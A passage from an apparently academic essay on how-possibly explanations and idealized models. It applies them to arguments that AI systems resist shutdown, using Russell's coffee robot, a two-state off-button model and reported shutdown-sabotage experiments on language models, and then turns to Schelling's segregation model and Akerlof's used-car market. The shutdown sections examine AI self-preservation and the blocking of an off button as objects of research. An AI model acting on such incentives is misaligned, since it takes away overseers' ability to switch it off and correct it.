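He also leaves open which of two easily confused kinds of possibility is involved. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is objectively possible if the world allows it to happen, whatever anyone knows. Before the blood test comes back, it is epistemically possible that a patient's fever is malaria. A negative result can rule that out, but it remains objectively possible for malaria to cause a fever.

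Paul Krugman's work on trade, published in 1979 and 1980, shows how one model can support claims of both kinds. Older theories explained trade by differences between countries, such as climate or skills, so it was puzzling that similar countries sold each other similar goods. Suppose two identical countries have 120 workers each, and every product takes 20 workers to set up and one more for each unit made. Without trade, each country might make four products, 10 units of each. If the countries make different products and exchange half their output, people in each country still get 40 units, but now of eight products instead of four. If people like variety, both countries gain from trade even though they are identical.

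Factories do have set-up costs and buyers do like variety, so the model is good evidence that trade can arise this way. This is a claim about objective possibility, and it would still be true if we discovered that France and Germany trade cars for some other reason. The claim that, for all we know, set-up costs explain their car trade is epistemic, and it would no longer be true after that discovery.

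Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of how culture spreads gives weaker support to an objective claim. Its agents sit on a square grid, and each can influence only its neighbours. Every agent has a list of cultural traits, and the more traits two neighbours share, the more likely one is to copy a further trait from the other. Neighbours grow more alike, yet separate cultural regions can last forever, because neighbours with nothing in common never copy each other. If they had even a tiny chance of doing so, any finite grid would eventually end up with a single culture. The model does suggest that differences could last a long time among people who influence each other, but the regions are permanent only because of a rule that Axelrod chose for simplicity and that real people rarely follow.

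Epistemic claims are easy to defend in alignment because nobody can yet determine a large model's goals with confidence. One can say "for all we know, it resists shutdown in order to protect its reward," and the less anyone has looked, the easier this is to defend. A theorem adds little support to such a claim. It can give more support to the objective claim that a certain kind of training can produce such resistance, provided the theorem's premises describe something that training really does.

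### Showing that and explaining how

Even a well-supported possibility may leave people puzzled. In *How to Explain How-Possibly*, Brainard distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. The explanation must be a potential explanation in roughly Hempel's sense, and must also relieve what Brainard calls an "imaginative frustration", so that the person not only knows that the thing is possible but can picture how it could come about.

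The log of a single sabotaged shutdown shows that sabotage is possible, but someone who shares LeCun and Zador's view of instincts may read it and still not understand how a machine came to do it. The coffee robot example explains how a reward could lead a machine to take steps that protect that reward. By contrast, a reader can check every step of the pairing argument in the power-seeking theorems and still be unable to picture an agent doing anything.

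Under Brainard's condition, whether something counts as an explanation depends on the person, because relief does. Elliot Olds, who raised instrumental convergence in the thread before Russell joined in, presumably had no frustration left to relieve. LeCun, who said he understood the argument, may have had none either. It would be odd if the coffee robot were an explanation for some readers of the thread and not for others. Dray would probably have accepted this, since for him the explanation answers a particular puzzlement, but this dependence on the reader makes Brainard's test more useful for judging how someone presents a result than for judging the result itself.

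Persson notes in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* that one potential explanation of how something happened is usually followed by others. This has happened with the shutdown experiments, where one potential explanation is that the instructions were misread and another is the incentive to finish the task. A reader then wants to know how the explanations compare as well as what each one is.

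*Elucidating and embedding* (Reinhard, 2025) uses research on the origin of life to accommodate both interests. An elucidating explanation specifies a possible process for the thing under study and demonstrates it. An embedding explanation shows where that thing fits in a suitably limited space of possibilities. Reinhard thinks distinguishing these functions reveals more about scientific practice than sorting explanations by the type of possibility, as Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff do.

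Both functions appear in the coffee robot example. The calculation with p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 elucidates, because it works through one agent's choice. The general condition, that pressing the button is better exactly when p is greater than 1 − γ, embeds that agent among all the others. In a square with p on one side and γ on the other, the robots that press the button fill half the area. The share of actual robots that would disable the person may not be half, because designers don't choose γ uniformly at random. A robot with γ = 0.99, for example, would press the button even in an office where only one errand in fifty ends in a switch-off.

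### Three claims about shutdown

The following claims sound alike, and a single paper could easily slide between them.

"An agent with no survival drive can have an incentive to disable the person who might switch it off." This is a global claim. Russell's MDP establishes it for optimal agents, and the claim would fail if he had miscalculated or included a survival drive in the reward. Using it as more than mathematics also requires showing that such incentives could arise in systems people can build.

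The statement "An incentive to finish the task could have led these language models to sabotage their shutdown mechanism" is a local claim about the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. It requires that the sabotage really happened, that training is known to produce a tendency to finish tasks, and that nothing in the record of these models and runs rules the explanation out. The claim would be weakened if the models sabotaged the mechanism just as often when they had nothing left to do. Evidence that they could also have misread their instructions does not refute it, because both explanations can be possible.

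The how-actually claim "These models sabotaged the mechanism because they had learned to put the task ahead of the instruction" has to be better supported than rival explanations. Something like Brandon's list would help, with evidence that training rewarded finishing tasks, that the reward produced the tendency, and that the tendency was at work in these runs. The last is the easiest to test. Suppose an experimenter varies the instructions and the state of the task, makes 100 runs of each combination, and counts the runs with sabotage (the figures are invented).

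| | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished | 60 | 20 |
| Task finished | 5 | 0 |

With the task unfinished, clear instructions cut the sabotage from 60 runs to 20. Misunderstanding could therefore account for about two thirds of it, and the how-actually claim is false as a general account of the 60. The claim fits the remaining 20 better, because the models had clear instructions in those runs and the sabotage disappeared once there was no task to finish. Rewording an instruction may do more than remove a misunderstanding, so this evidence is not conclusive. If clear instructions had eliminated the sabotage, the how-actually claim would have been very hard to defend and the local claim much weaker, but Russell's calculation would be as good as it was in 2019.

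## How an idealized model can teach about real systems

Because Russell's calculation doesn't depend on any experiment, it can't support a claim about language models until someone adds a premise that connects the two. Philosophers of science have proposed several such premises, mostly in arguments about economics, where theorists also study imaginary agents in very small worlds. These premises require different evidence, so a researcher who cites a model needs to know which one the argument depends on.

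A model even smaller than Russell's is enough to compare them. A machine is either On or Off. While On, it earns 1 unit of reward per step by working, but a person may press its off button at the end of each step. The machine can divert some of its effort to blocking the button, which keeps it On but lowers its reward for that step by c.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
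| On | work | 1 | Off with probability q, otherwise On |
| On | block | 1 − c | On |
| Off | none | 0 | Off |

An agent that always works gets 1 now and, with probability 1 − q, is in the same position one step later. Its expected return W therefore satisfies W = 1 + γ(1 − q)W. Solving this, and writing B for the return of an agent that always blocks, gives

W = 1/(1 − γ + γq) and B = (1 − c)/(1 − γ)

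Blocking is better exactly when c is less than γq/(1 − γ + γq). With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, that limit is about 0.47. If c = 0.2, blocking returns 8 and working returns about 5.3, so the optimal agent blocks the button. If c = 0.5, blocking returns only 5, so the agent leaves the button alone.

### Testing a verbal argument

Servedio and colleagues (2014) describe how biologists use proof-of-concept models to test whether the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its assumptions. The Hawk-Dove model can serve as one because it refutes the argument that selection on individuals cannot produce restraint.

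The off-button model, like the coffee robot, is a counterexample to the argument that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself. It also exposes a gap in a common opposing argument, that a machine which earns reward only while it is on will stop people from switching it off. When the penalty for blocking the off button is 0.5, such a machine lets people switch it off. The argument also needs the premise that the penalty for blocking is small enough.

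The repaired argument applies to a trained system if its assumptions are true of that system, but taken literally they never are.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "conceptual exploration" for work that examines the properties of models without asking how they relate to the world. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden suggests that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is an example, since one can read it as a proof that an earlier approach to welfare economics was incoherent. But he denies that the economic models he most admires are only conceptual exploration, because their authors spend so many pages on real markets and cities. He compares those models to concept cars, which hint at a production car that somebody still has to build.

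Power-seeking theorems are in a similar position. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for agents the theorem doesn't cover, which is a stronger claim than that their reasoning is valid.

### Credible worlds

A proof about the off-button machine covers one combination of circumstances in which, for example, Off is permanent and the person never changes tactics. People want to know whether the same incentive has the same effect in other combinations, including real ones. Sugden argues that they can't deduce this from the proof, because a deductive conclusion is never stronger than its premises. He thinks they infer it by induction, much as they generalise from cases they have seen to cases they haven't.

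Let F be the cause in the model (the machine earns reward only while it is On, and can block the button with little effort) and R the result (it blocks the button). In the model, F causes R. Sugden describes three ways to reason from this to a claim about real systems.

| Inference | What we know about the real world | What we conclude about it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | F operates and R occurs | F causes R |
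| Prediction | F operates | R occurs |
| Abduction | R occurs | F operates |

A developer who expects sabotage because they know training gave the system such an incentive is making a prediction. Inferring the incentive from the record of sabotage alone is abduction, which looks especially risky here because a system that misread its instructions could leave the same record.

One way to strengthen any of these inferences is to change the model's assumptions and check whether the result still holds. Suppose the person always switches the machine back on after one step. Working then returns about 9.2, compared with 8 for blocking, and blocking is better only if its penalty is less than about 0.08. The original result therefore depended largely on Off being permanent.

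Sugden values such checks but notes that they only compare models with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that he takes the idea of a model as a stand-in world too literally. They see modelling as an extension of our own reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and these checks as tests of how reliable that reasoning is. The restart example partly supports them, because anyone who skipped it would have overlooked an assumption that matters. But adding more variants of the formal model cannot show whether a particular language model treats the end of a run as permanent, or has any preference about it.

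Sugden relies on credibility to connect a model to the real world. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit can reasonably expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work in all four. Sugden thinks an imaginary city could take Baltimore's place in this inference, provided we accept that such a city could exist, given what we know about how the world works. He compares this to realistic fiction. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can make him a 48-year-old named Frank who lives in Ipswich, and readers will accept these details as long as he doesn't act out of character.

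The assumptions of a credible model must be consistent with each other and with what we know about real causes. When Zador complained that people would fight back against a robot that disabled them, he was objecting to the credibility of Russell's world. The off-button model is open to the same objection, since a person who goes on pressing a blocked button forever is not believable.

On Sugden's account, we can infer something about a trained system from the two-state machine only if we accept that both belong to the same category, such as agents that pursue a goal over time and can interfere with their own shutdown. Turner's later doubts about his early theorems are relevant because, if training does not produce agents that pursue reward, the trained system and the machine may have too little in common to support the induction.

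A credible outcome can be rare. Suppose two animals contest a territory that one of them owns, with the same payoffs as in the Hawk-Dove model. If owners always fight and intruders always retreat, no animal gains by behaving differently. The opposite custom, in which owners retreat and intruders fight, is just as stable, because an owner who fought would get −4 instead of 0, and an intruder who only displayed would get 1 instead of 2. Biologists call this kind of outcome paradoxical. Sugden notes in a 2009 sequel that Maynard Smith later learned of a few apparent cases in nature and took their rarity as support for the hypothesis that such outcomes are possible but unlikely. Maynard Smith needed observations of animals to draw that conclusion, since the payoffs favour neither custom.

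### Isolation and surrogate systems

An astronomer studying the gravity between the sun and one planet can set the pull of all other planets and moons to zero. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, considers this typical of a large class of models. An experimenter uses physical controls to isolate one factor or mechanism from everything that might disturb it, and a theorist does the same with false assumptions. The model then acts as a surrogate system, which the theorist examines directly to learn indirectly about the target.

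A surrogate only needs to resemble its target sufficiently in the relevant respects. Which respects are relevant depends on the purpose and the audience, and modellers explain their choice in what Mäki calls a commentary. In a sensible commentary on the off-button model, they would claim a match only in the mechanism, not in the number of states or the exact rewards. The mechanism is that a system achieves less if it is off, can influence whether that happens, and acts accordingly. If theorists explore the model and nobody cares whether anything real has this mechanism, Mäki calls the model a substitute system, because it has replaced the world as the object of study.

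Sugden objected that theorists often put things into a model that don't exist in reality, so they can't merely be removing disturbances. Mäki replies that such additions often serve to remove something. Economists who assume perfectly informed buyers seem to add an impossible mental power, but the assumption removes the search for information. Similarly, chemists may add a purifying agent to obtain a pure substance. On this reading, assuming a perfect policy in the off-button model removes learning and mistakes from it.

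The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff points out in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013) that this defence has a weakness, because theorists often idealize the very factor they claim to isolate. The astronomer does not alter the gravity between the sun and the planet, but the off-button model exaggerates its factor of interest, the agent's pursuit of future reward, by assuming a perfect policy. Mäki's route therefore requires evidence that the trained system has a goal it can achieve only while running, and that this goal still affects its choices when it pursues the goal imperfectly. Krakovna and Kramar assume the first of these conditions when they assume that an agent learns a goal at all.

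A researcher with less evidence can draw a weaker conclusion. Mäki calls a mechanism conceivable if it fits our general beliefs about the target, and plausible if we think it probably operates there. General beliefs about machine learning may be enough to make the off-button mechanism conceivable in a language model. A researcher would need specific information about that model or similar ones to call the mechanism plausible.

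Mäki thinks his account and Sugden's complement each other, and for most purposes they do, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same complaint. If credibility matters most, the assumption that the person never reacts to a blocked button counts against the model. If the aim is to isolate an incentive, the model can legitimately leave out the person's reaction, just as the astronomer leaves out Jupiter. Zador's objection would then bear on what happens when one adds the reaction back to the model.

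### Stable capacities

In mechanics, it is easy to add back the factors that a model leaves out. If gravity pulls a nail down with a force of 10 units and a magnet pulls it up with 4, the net force is 6 units downward. Gravity makes the same contribution with or without the magnet, so physicists can study it alone and use the result elsewhere. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, calls such a stable power a capacity. On her view, isolating a factor teaches us about other situations only if we have independent reason to think that it has a capacity.

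John Stuart Mill believed that all social causes combine in roughly this way, because society consists of individuals. Sugden finds this argument inadequate, since it doesn't show that a cause which has a certain effect in one set of circumstances will have it in another. Hausman defends the assumption by arguing that it is implicit in most applications of economic models and has been successful. Sugden answers that economists may have succeeded because they used models only where they had other grounds for trusting the inference.

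Cartwright adds that economics has few basic principles, so theorists have to fill their models with assumptions about structure, and their conclusions depend on those assumptions. This is a serious problem for the off-button model, because one structural change, in which the person restarts the machine, reversed the agent's choice. Someone who knows that real shutdowns are often followed by restarts has a specific reason not to apply the original result to those cases. Sugden calls Cartwright "particularly uncompromising" in rejecting inductions she considers ungrounded.

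Capacities matter to anyone who wants to train a system to accept shutdown. Suppose that training acts like the magnet and opposes the incentive to stay on, raising the cost of blocking from 0.2 to 0.6. Blocking then returns 4, and the agent leaves the button alone. But training has only outweighed the incentive, which is still present. If the work becomes twice as valuable, working returns about 10.5 and blocking returns 14, so the agent blocks the button again.

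Training might instead remove the incentive, for example by leading the agent to value each step in Off as highly as a step of work. Blocking would then waste effort, however valuable the work became. A researcher who applies the off-button result to a trained system is assuming that training left the incentive in place. In principle, the researcher could test this by raising the value of the task and checking whether the sabotage returns.

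### Minimal models

All of these routes require the model and the target to share something. Grüne-Yanoff has argued since 2009 that people can also learn from minimal models, which share almost nothing with a target. Other philosophers in the debate quote his definition, on which these models "lack any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world", are not constrained by natural laws and do not isolate any real factors. He counts it as learning when a model justifies changing one's confidence in a hypothesis about the world, but not when it only helps someone think of the hypothesis.

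Grüne-Yanoff has in mind hypotheses that something is necessary or impossible, such as "segregation requires racist preferences". A relevant possibility in which segregation arises without those preferences is enough to refute this hypothesis, and he thinks Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation provides such a possibility. The model need not resemble any actual city.

Grüne-Yanoff's 2013 paper describes other ways to learn from a model. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers modelled how large fish deal with the small cleaner fish that eat their parasites. The puzzle was why the large fish did not eat the cleaners afterwards. Trivers found that sparing a cleaner could benefit the large fish if, among other things, new cleaners were hard to find, cleaners lived long enough to be useful again and the same fish could meet repeatedly. According to Grüne-Yanoff, nobody had yet established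 that these conditions held, but the model gave biologists good reason to think that such an explanation was possible, and a list of things to look for on the reef.

People can also learn from a model's failure. Robert Axtell and colleagues used soil and weather data to simulate a vanished Native American settlement in the southwestern United States. In their simulation, households decided whether to grow, split or leave based on their harvests. None of the decision rules the researchers tried reproduced the actual, complete exodus. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that this failure should raise our confidence that something else, such as a cultural attraction elsewhere, played a part.

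The off-button model can teach in both ways. It suggests what to look for in a trained system, including a goal that extends beyond the present step, some influence over the button, and a way to use that influence without giving up much reward. It also fails in an informative way when γ = 0, because an agent that cares only about the present step will never give up immediate reward to keep running. If a trained system did so, immediate reward could not explain all its behaviour.

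Grüne-Yanoff adds that people learn nothing from a model if it presents a possibility everyone already accepts. A reader who shared LeCun and Zador's view of survival instincts could therefore learn something from the off-button model, but one who already accepted instrumental convergence could not.

### Fumagalli's objection

Roberto Fumagalli thinks this account can't work as stated. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and the longer *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he objects that its defenders never explain which features of a minimal model are supposed to justify a change of mind. If the model has no connection to the target, it is hard to see why facts about the model should affect our confidence in claims about the target. He concludes that we can learn nothing about a target from a minimal model unless we add information or presuppositions about the target.

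The off-button model shows how much the added information matters. It can refute the claim that no machine people can build will resist shutdown without a survival drive, but only if its two-state machine represents something people could build. If we learned that no training method could give a system a preference about anything beyond its next action, the calculation would still be correct, but it would no longer count against the claim. A reader who takes the model as a refutation is therefore relying on a belief about training that the model doesn't contain.

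Fumagalli also sees a problem with the definition of a minimal model. Almost any two things resemble each other in some respect, so perhaps no model is minimal in the strict sense, in which case the thesis that we can learn from such models is empty. Grüne-Yanoff sometimes hints at a broader definition, which includes models that nobody has yet shown to resemble a target. But such a model might resemble its target very closely, and few people doubt that we can learn from a model that does, so Fumagalli thinks the broader definition makes the question trivial.

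Grüne-Yanoff had already conceded part of this. He wrote in 2013 that we learn from such a model only in combination with what we already know and believe, and that the model helps us draw inferences from those beliefs. He did not consider this a special weakness, because models that do represent a target also depend on background knowledge. For example, an engineer who tests a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel has to know that its wings have the right proportions. Fumagalli acknowledged that some of Grüne-Yanoff's remarks fit the weaker thesis that minimal models can teach us something once we add empirical information, but he knew of nobody who had openly given up the stronger thesis for it.

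Lorenzo Casini's *Not-so-minimal Models*, published before Fumagalli's paper, argues that minimal models can do even more than Grüne-Yanoff claimed. Its examples are simulations of financial markets, including one by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi. In that simulation, some traders buy when the price is below an asset's underlying value, while others follow price trends and the general mood. Traders switch between the groups according to which seems more profitable. Real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, which standard theory does not predict. The simulation reproduces this pattern even though changes in the underlying value do not follow it. Turbulence begins when the share of trend-followers passes a critical level. Casini argues that the simulation explains a real phenomenon, provided that it is externally valid, meaning that its results hold outside the model.

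That condition is demanding, because to know that the result holds in real markets, an economist needs information about them, which Fumagalli says is missing. He does note that Casini's definition of a minimal model is looser, since it allows some connection with the world.

In a 2022 paper, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff tried to dissolve the dispute by arguing that the two sides had different kinds of possibility in mind. Grüne-Yanoff had said in 2013 that he mainly meant epistemic possibility, whereas Fumagalli's demand for information about the target makes most sense for claims about objective possibility. On this reading, the off-button model could support a claim about epistemic possibility in a trained system, but not one about objective possibility.

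Fumagalli does not accept this compromise in a later conference abstract, *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*. He attributes to Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff the further view that minimal models can justify claims about objective possibility, and argues that the models cannot do so by themselves. He defends this against six objections, some of which appeal to imaginary worlds, hypothetical targets or bare logical possibility. Logical possibility seems a weak basis for such claims, because it is easy to write a consistent model, even one in which pressing the off button makes the machine run faster. Fumagalli accepts that highly idealized models can give us valuable knowledge of what is possible. He would drop only the strictest definitions of a minimal model, and it is hard to see what would be lost by doing so.

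Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, offers a more promising basis for objective claims. She treats a model as a counterpart that resembles its target in relevant ways, so what we observe in the model can justify a claim about what is possible for the target. This requires the resemblance that minimal models lack, so we need to know something about the target.

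Her proposal suits the off-button model well, because an engineer can build the model. A standard reinforcement-learning program that stores one estimated value for each action and tries both actions often enough will learn to block the button when γ = 0.9, q = 0.1 and c = 0.2. That program would be a real trained system, so it would settle the objective question for at least one such system. But it would contain only two learned numbers, one for working and one for blocking. Anyone who concludes from it that a language model could learn the same behaviour would still have to say how the two are similar. The strongest evidence for that similarity would come from studying the language model.

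## Schelling's segregation model and Akerlof's market for lemons

Researchers have had only a few years to gather such evidence about language models, while economists and sociologists have had half a century to test Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities and George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Sugden built his account of credible worlds on these two idealized models. Both began as how-possibly results and left questions that only data could answer.

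### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. The counters came in two colours, which stood for black and white residents. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it, or fewer at the edge. A counter is content if at least half of its neighbours share its colour, so an even mix is acceptable. If it is discontented, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Counters that become discontented along the way move afterwards, and the process continues until all are content.

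The smaller board below has five counters of each colour, X and O, and two empty squares, marked with dots.

| | Start | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | X X O O | X X O O | X X O O | X X O O | X X O O |
| Middle row | X O · O | X · O O | X X O O | X X O O | X X O O |
| Bottom row | O · X X | O · X X | O · · X | · · O X | · X O · |

Only two of the ten counters are discontented at the start. The O in the second square of the middle row has two O's among its six neighbours, and the X in the third square of the bottom row has one X among three. The O moves one square to the right, where three of its six neighbours are O's. This move makes two other counters discontented, because the O in the bottom left corner loses its only O neighbour and the X in the bottom right corner now has two O's beside it instead of one. The X from the third square of the bottom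 row then takes the square that the first O left, the corner O moves to the right side, and the corner X moves to the left. The X's end up on the left and the O's on the right, although no counter needed more than half of its neighbours to match it in order to be content.

On Schelling's full board, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented at the start. On average, 53% of an O's neighbours and 46% of an X's neighbours shared its colour. When the moves ended, the figures were about 83% and 80%. Schelling got an even stronger result when he moved the counters in a different order: two thirds of them had no neighbours of the other colour.

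The amount of segregation depended on the preferences Schelling assigned to the counters. When at least half of a counter's neighbours had to share its colour, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by at least four to one. When the requirement was about a third, the ratio was below 1.5 to 1, and Schelling called the segregation slight. In another variant, each counter needed three neighbours of its own colour, and the number of the other colour didn't matter. Just over 75% of neighbours still ended up alike.

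Schelling's checkerboard is a counterexample to the claim that a strongly segregated city must contain strongly prejudiced people, but it doesn't establish why Chicago or Detroit is segregated. Schelling had set aside organised discrimination and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he did not claim that either was weaker than individual choice. According to Bruch and Mare's *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), he noted that all of Chicago's mixed neighbourhoods in 1940 (between 25% and 75% nonwhite) became entirely nonwhite over the next ten years. The checkerboard could explain that change, but so could landlords elsewhere in the city who refused black tenants.

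The online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American segregation. This denial is also a historical claim, so it needs historical evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

### Survey answers and a programming error

The most obvious premise to check was the counters' rule for moving, which is a step function. Under this rule, a neighbourhood with 49% of a counter's own colour is as bad as one with none, and a neighbourhood with 51% is as good as one with only that colour.

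In 1976, interviewers for the Detroit Area Study showed residents cards depicting fifteen houses, with their own in the middle and varying racial mixes around it, and asked whether they would move into each neighbourhood. About 71% of white respondents said they would move into an area that was 7% black, half into one that was 21% black, 26% into one that was 36% black and 16% into one that was 57% black. By 1992, more than 40% said they would move into the 36% black area and about 28% into the 57% black area. Almost all black respondents strongly preferred areas where neither group had an overwhelming majority.

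These percentages fall gradually, but people with sharp limits at different levels would together produce the same pattern, so the percentages alone don't rule out individual thresholds. Bruch and Mare report that they also fitted models in which respondents of the same race could differ, and found no threshold there either.

They then simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings in which residents choose partly by preference and partly by chance. If x is the share of a resident's own group in a neighbourhood, and F(x) is how much the resident likes that share, the probability of choosing neighbourhood j is

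exp(βF(xⱼ)) / (the sum of exp(βF(xₖ)) over every available neighbourhood k)

For a step preference, F is 1 when x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For a linear preference, F is x. The number β sets how much a resident's choice depends on preference rather than chance. A resident with a step preference who is offered one acceptable and one unacceptable home picks the unacceptable one 27% of the time when β = 1, 5% when β = 3 and practically never when β = 55.

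Bruch and Mare measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix and 1 when the groups are completely separate. They reported that step preferences produced high segregation, while linear preferences left the index near 0.1 whatever the value of β. The preferences they had estimated from the surveys produced a similarly low index. In the article, which won three prizes, they concluded that racial preferences alone might not account for the segregation of American cities.

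The article was wrong about the linear and survey preferences. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce its results for either. They had different programmers write two versions of the simulation in different languages, and the versions agreed with each other but not with the article. After a million rounds with β = 55, linear preferences produced even more segregation than step preferences did.

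A version with only two neighbourhoods, which one can work out by hand, shows why β matters so much. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, a share m of the white residents lives in the first neighbourhood, and the same share of the black residents lives in the second. If everyone chooses afresh with a linear preference, the share in the next round is

1/(1 + exp(−β(2m − 1)))

If the groups start completely separated (m = 1) and β = 1, the share falls to 0.73, then 0.61, then 0.56, and continues towards an even mix. With the same start and β = 3, it falls to 0.95, then 0.94, and settles at about 0.93. If m exceeds one half by a small amount d, the excess in the next round is about βd/2, so it shrinks when β is below 2 and grows when β is above 2. In the comparison of preferences that Bruch and Mare had plotted, the linear case used β = 1, where chance is strong enough to mix the groups.

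In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) acknowledged an error in their code and withdrew the claim that realistic preferences could not produce high segregation. With the corrected program, the Detroit preferences do produce it. They still maintained that the shape of preferences matters, because step preferences produce more segregation than linear ones when β is low. They argued that linear preferences gave a higher figure at β = 55 because the simulation stopped too early. Linear preferences separate the groups faster, but step preferences eventually reach the same level of segregation.

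Van de Rijt and colleagues also found that even residents whose first choice is an even mix can end up segregated if their choices are rarely random. Bruch and Mare replied that this result came from an unusual preference, which peaks sharply at 50% and favours an area entirely of one's own group over one entirely of the other. When they gave everyone the preferences of Detroit's black respondents, who accepted a wide range of mixtures, the segregation index stayed near 0.1, but it was very high with the preferences of white respondents.

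After the correction, the survey evidence strengthens Schelling's case, because his mechanism works with preferences that real people reported. But the evidence doesn't show how much of Detroit's segregation the mechanism caused. The simulated city had no incomes, mortgage lenders or landlords, and what people say about a card may differ from what they do when they move.

### Akerlof's used cars

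Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. He said he chose cars because they made the problem concrete and easy to follow, rather than for realism.

Suppose car quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see x, so all cars sell at one price p.

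At a price of p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2, so a buyer will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. At a price of 1, for example, the average car on offer is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56. At every price above zero, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than its price, so no car sells. If both sides could see the quality, or if neither could, every car could change hands, provided the buyers had enough money. The lost trades would have created half a unit of value per car on average.

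The collapse depends on buyers valuing quality only 1.5 times as much as owners do. If buyers value it k times as much, they will pay up to kp/2 at price p, which is at least p only when k is 2 or more. At k = 1.9 the market still collapses. At k = 2.2 and a price of 2, every owner is willing to sell, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay up to 2.2, so the whole stock can sell.

The outcome also depends on the worst cars. If k stays at 1.5 but an inspector removes every car with a quality below 1, then at a price of 2 all the remaining cars are on offer. Their average quality is 1.5 and buyers value them at 2.25, so all of them can sell. If the inspector removes only the cars below 0.5, the highest price that buyers will accept is 1.5. At that price, two thirds of the remaining cars sell and the best third stay with their owners. Economists call this adverse selection, because the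 goods that reach the market are worse than those that stay off it.

The calculation proves that unequal information alone can destroy a market in which every sale would have benefited both sides. It can't show that this happens to used cars, and people still buy them, so that market has not collapsed completely. Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and licences to counteract the problem. A useful test therefore has to look for a milder effect, in which the cars people sell are worse than the cars they keep.

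Akerlof offered some evidence from medical insurance, where the buyer has the hidden information. As the price rises, the people who keep buying are increasingly those who expect to need treatment. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. But he also noted that most medical insurance in the United States was group insurance, and that the groups were made up largely of people healthy enough to have a job. Coverage could therefore fall after 65 simply because people retire.

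### Pickup trucks and Swiss inspections

Bond published the first direct test on vehicles in 1982. According to Hoffer and Pratt (1987), in *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules*, he had no repair records for cars, so he used a 1977 government survey of pickup trucks. He compared the maintenance of trucks bought new with that of trucks bought used and found no significant difference. He suggested that warranties and dealers' reputations had narrowed the information gap.

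Hoffer and Pratt had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same survey in 1984. They grouped its more than 13,000 trucks differently, comparing those bought used within the past year with all the rest, and found significantly higher maintenance costs among the recent purchases. Bond adopted some of their changes and again found no lemons market, although *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) reports that he did find more frequent repairs among recently traded trucks over ten years old.

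Even if traded trucks are worse, their buyers may know it. Someone good at repairs may buy a bad truck at a low price. Emons and Sheldon therefore tested separately whether sellers put worse cars on the market and whether buyers were uncertain about the cars' quality. They studied 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City, where the authorities inspected cars every three years and sometimes also when an owner sold one.

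| Reason for inspection | Inspections | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 3,363 | 25% |
| Private sale | 165 | 47% |
| Sale by a dealer | 1,626 | 17% |

After allowing for mileage and other differences, they estimated that a privately sold car had a 27% higher chance of a defect than a car picked at random, and that a dealer's car had a 10% lower chance. Dealers probably repair what they find before the inspection. This fits both Akerlof's expectation that institutions would counteract the problem and Bond's explanation.

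To test for buyers' uncertainty, Emons and Sheldon looked at how the chance of resale changed with the length of ownership. If buyers discover hidden defects and try to pass the car on, they should be most likely to resell it early. The chance of resale did decline as ownership went on. That could also happen if people soon learn that a good car doesn't suit them, but better cars were less likely to reappear on the market shortly after a sale, which points to defects. They concluded that the lemons problem was real but apparently not widespread.

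Other studies also found adverse selection in some places and not in others. Genesove's *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (1993) compared auction prices for new-car dealers, who tend to send their trade-ins to auction indiscriminately, with prices for dealers who sell only used cars and are more selective. If buyers fear that the selective dealers keep the best cars, they should pay those dealers less, and Emons and Sheldon report that Genesove found evidence of this. *The Markup for Lemons*, a study of American and British prices from about 1953 to 1973, found that the trade continued, with signs of lemons in some periods and adverse selection as cars aged. In baseball, Lehn (1984) found that players who changed teams as free agents spent more time on the disabled list than players who renewed their contracts.

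In 1972, Wisconsin tried to remedy the problem by requiring dealers to tell buyers in writing about significant defects that a reasonable check would reveal. Hoffer and Pratt found that people who bought used pickups there spent no less on maintenance in the following year than buyers in Iowa and Minnesota, and concluded that the law had been ineffective. The same figures would also fit a market in which dealers' concern for their reputations had already largely protected buyers from hidden defects.

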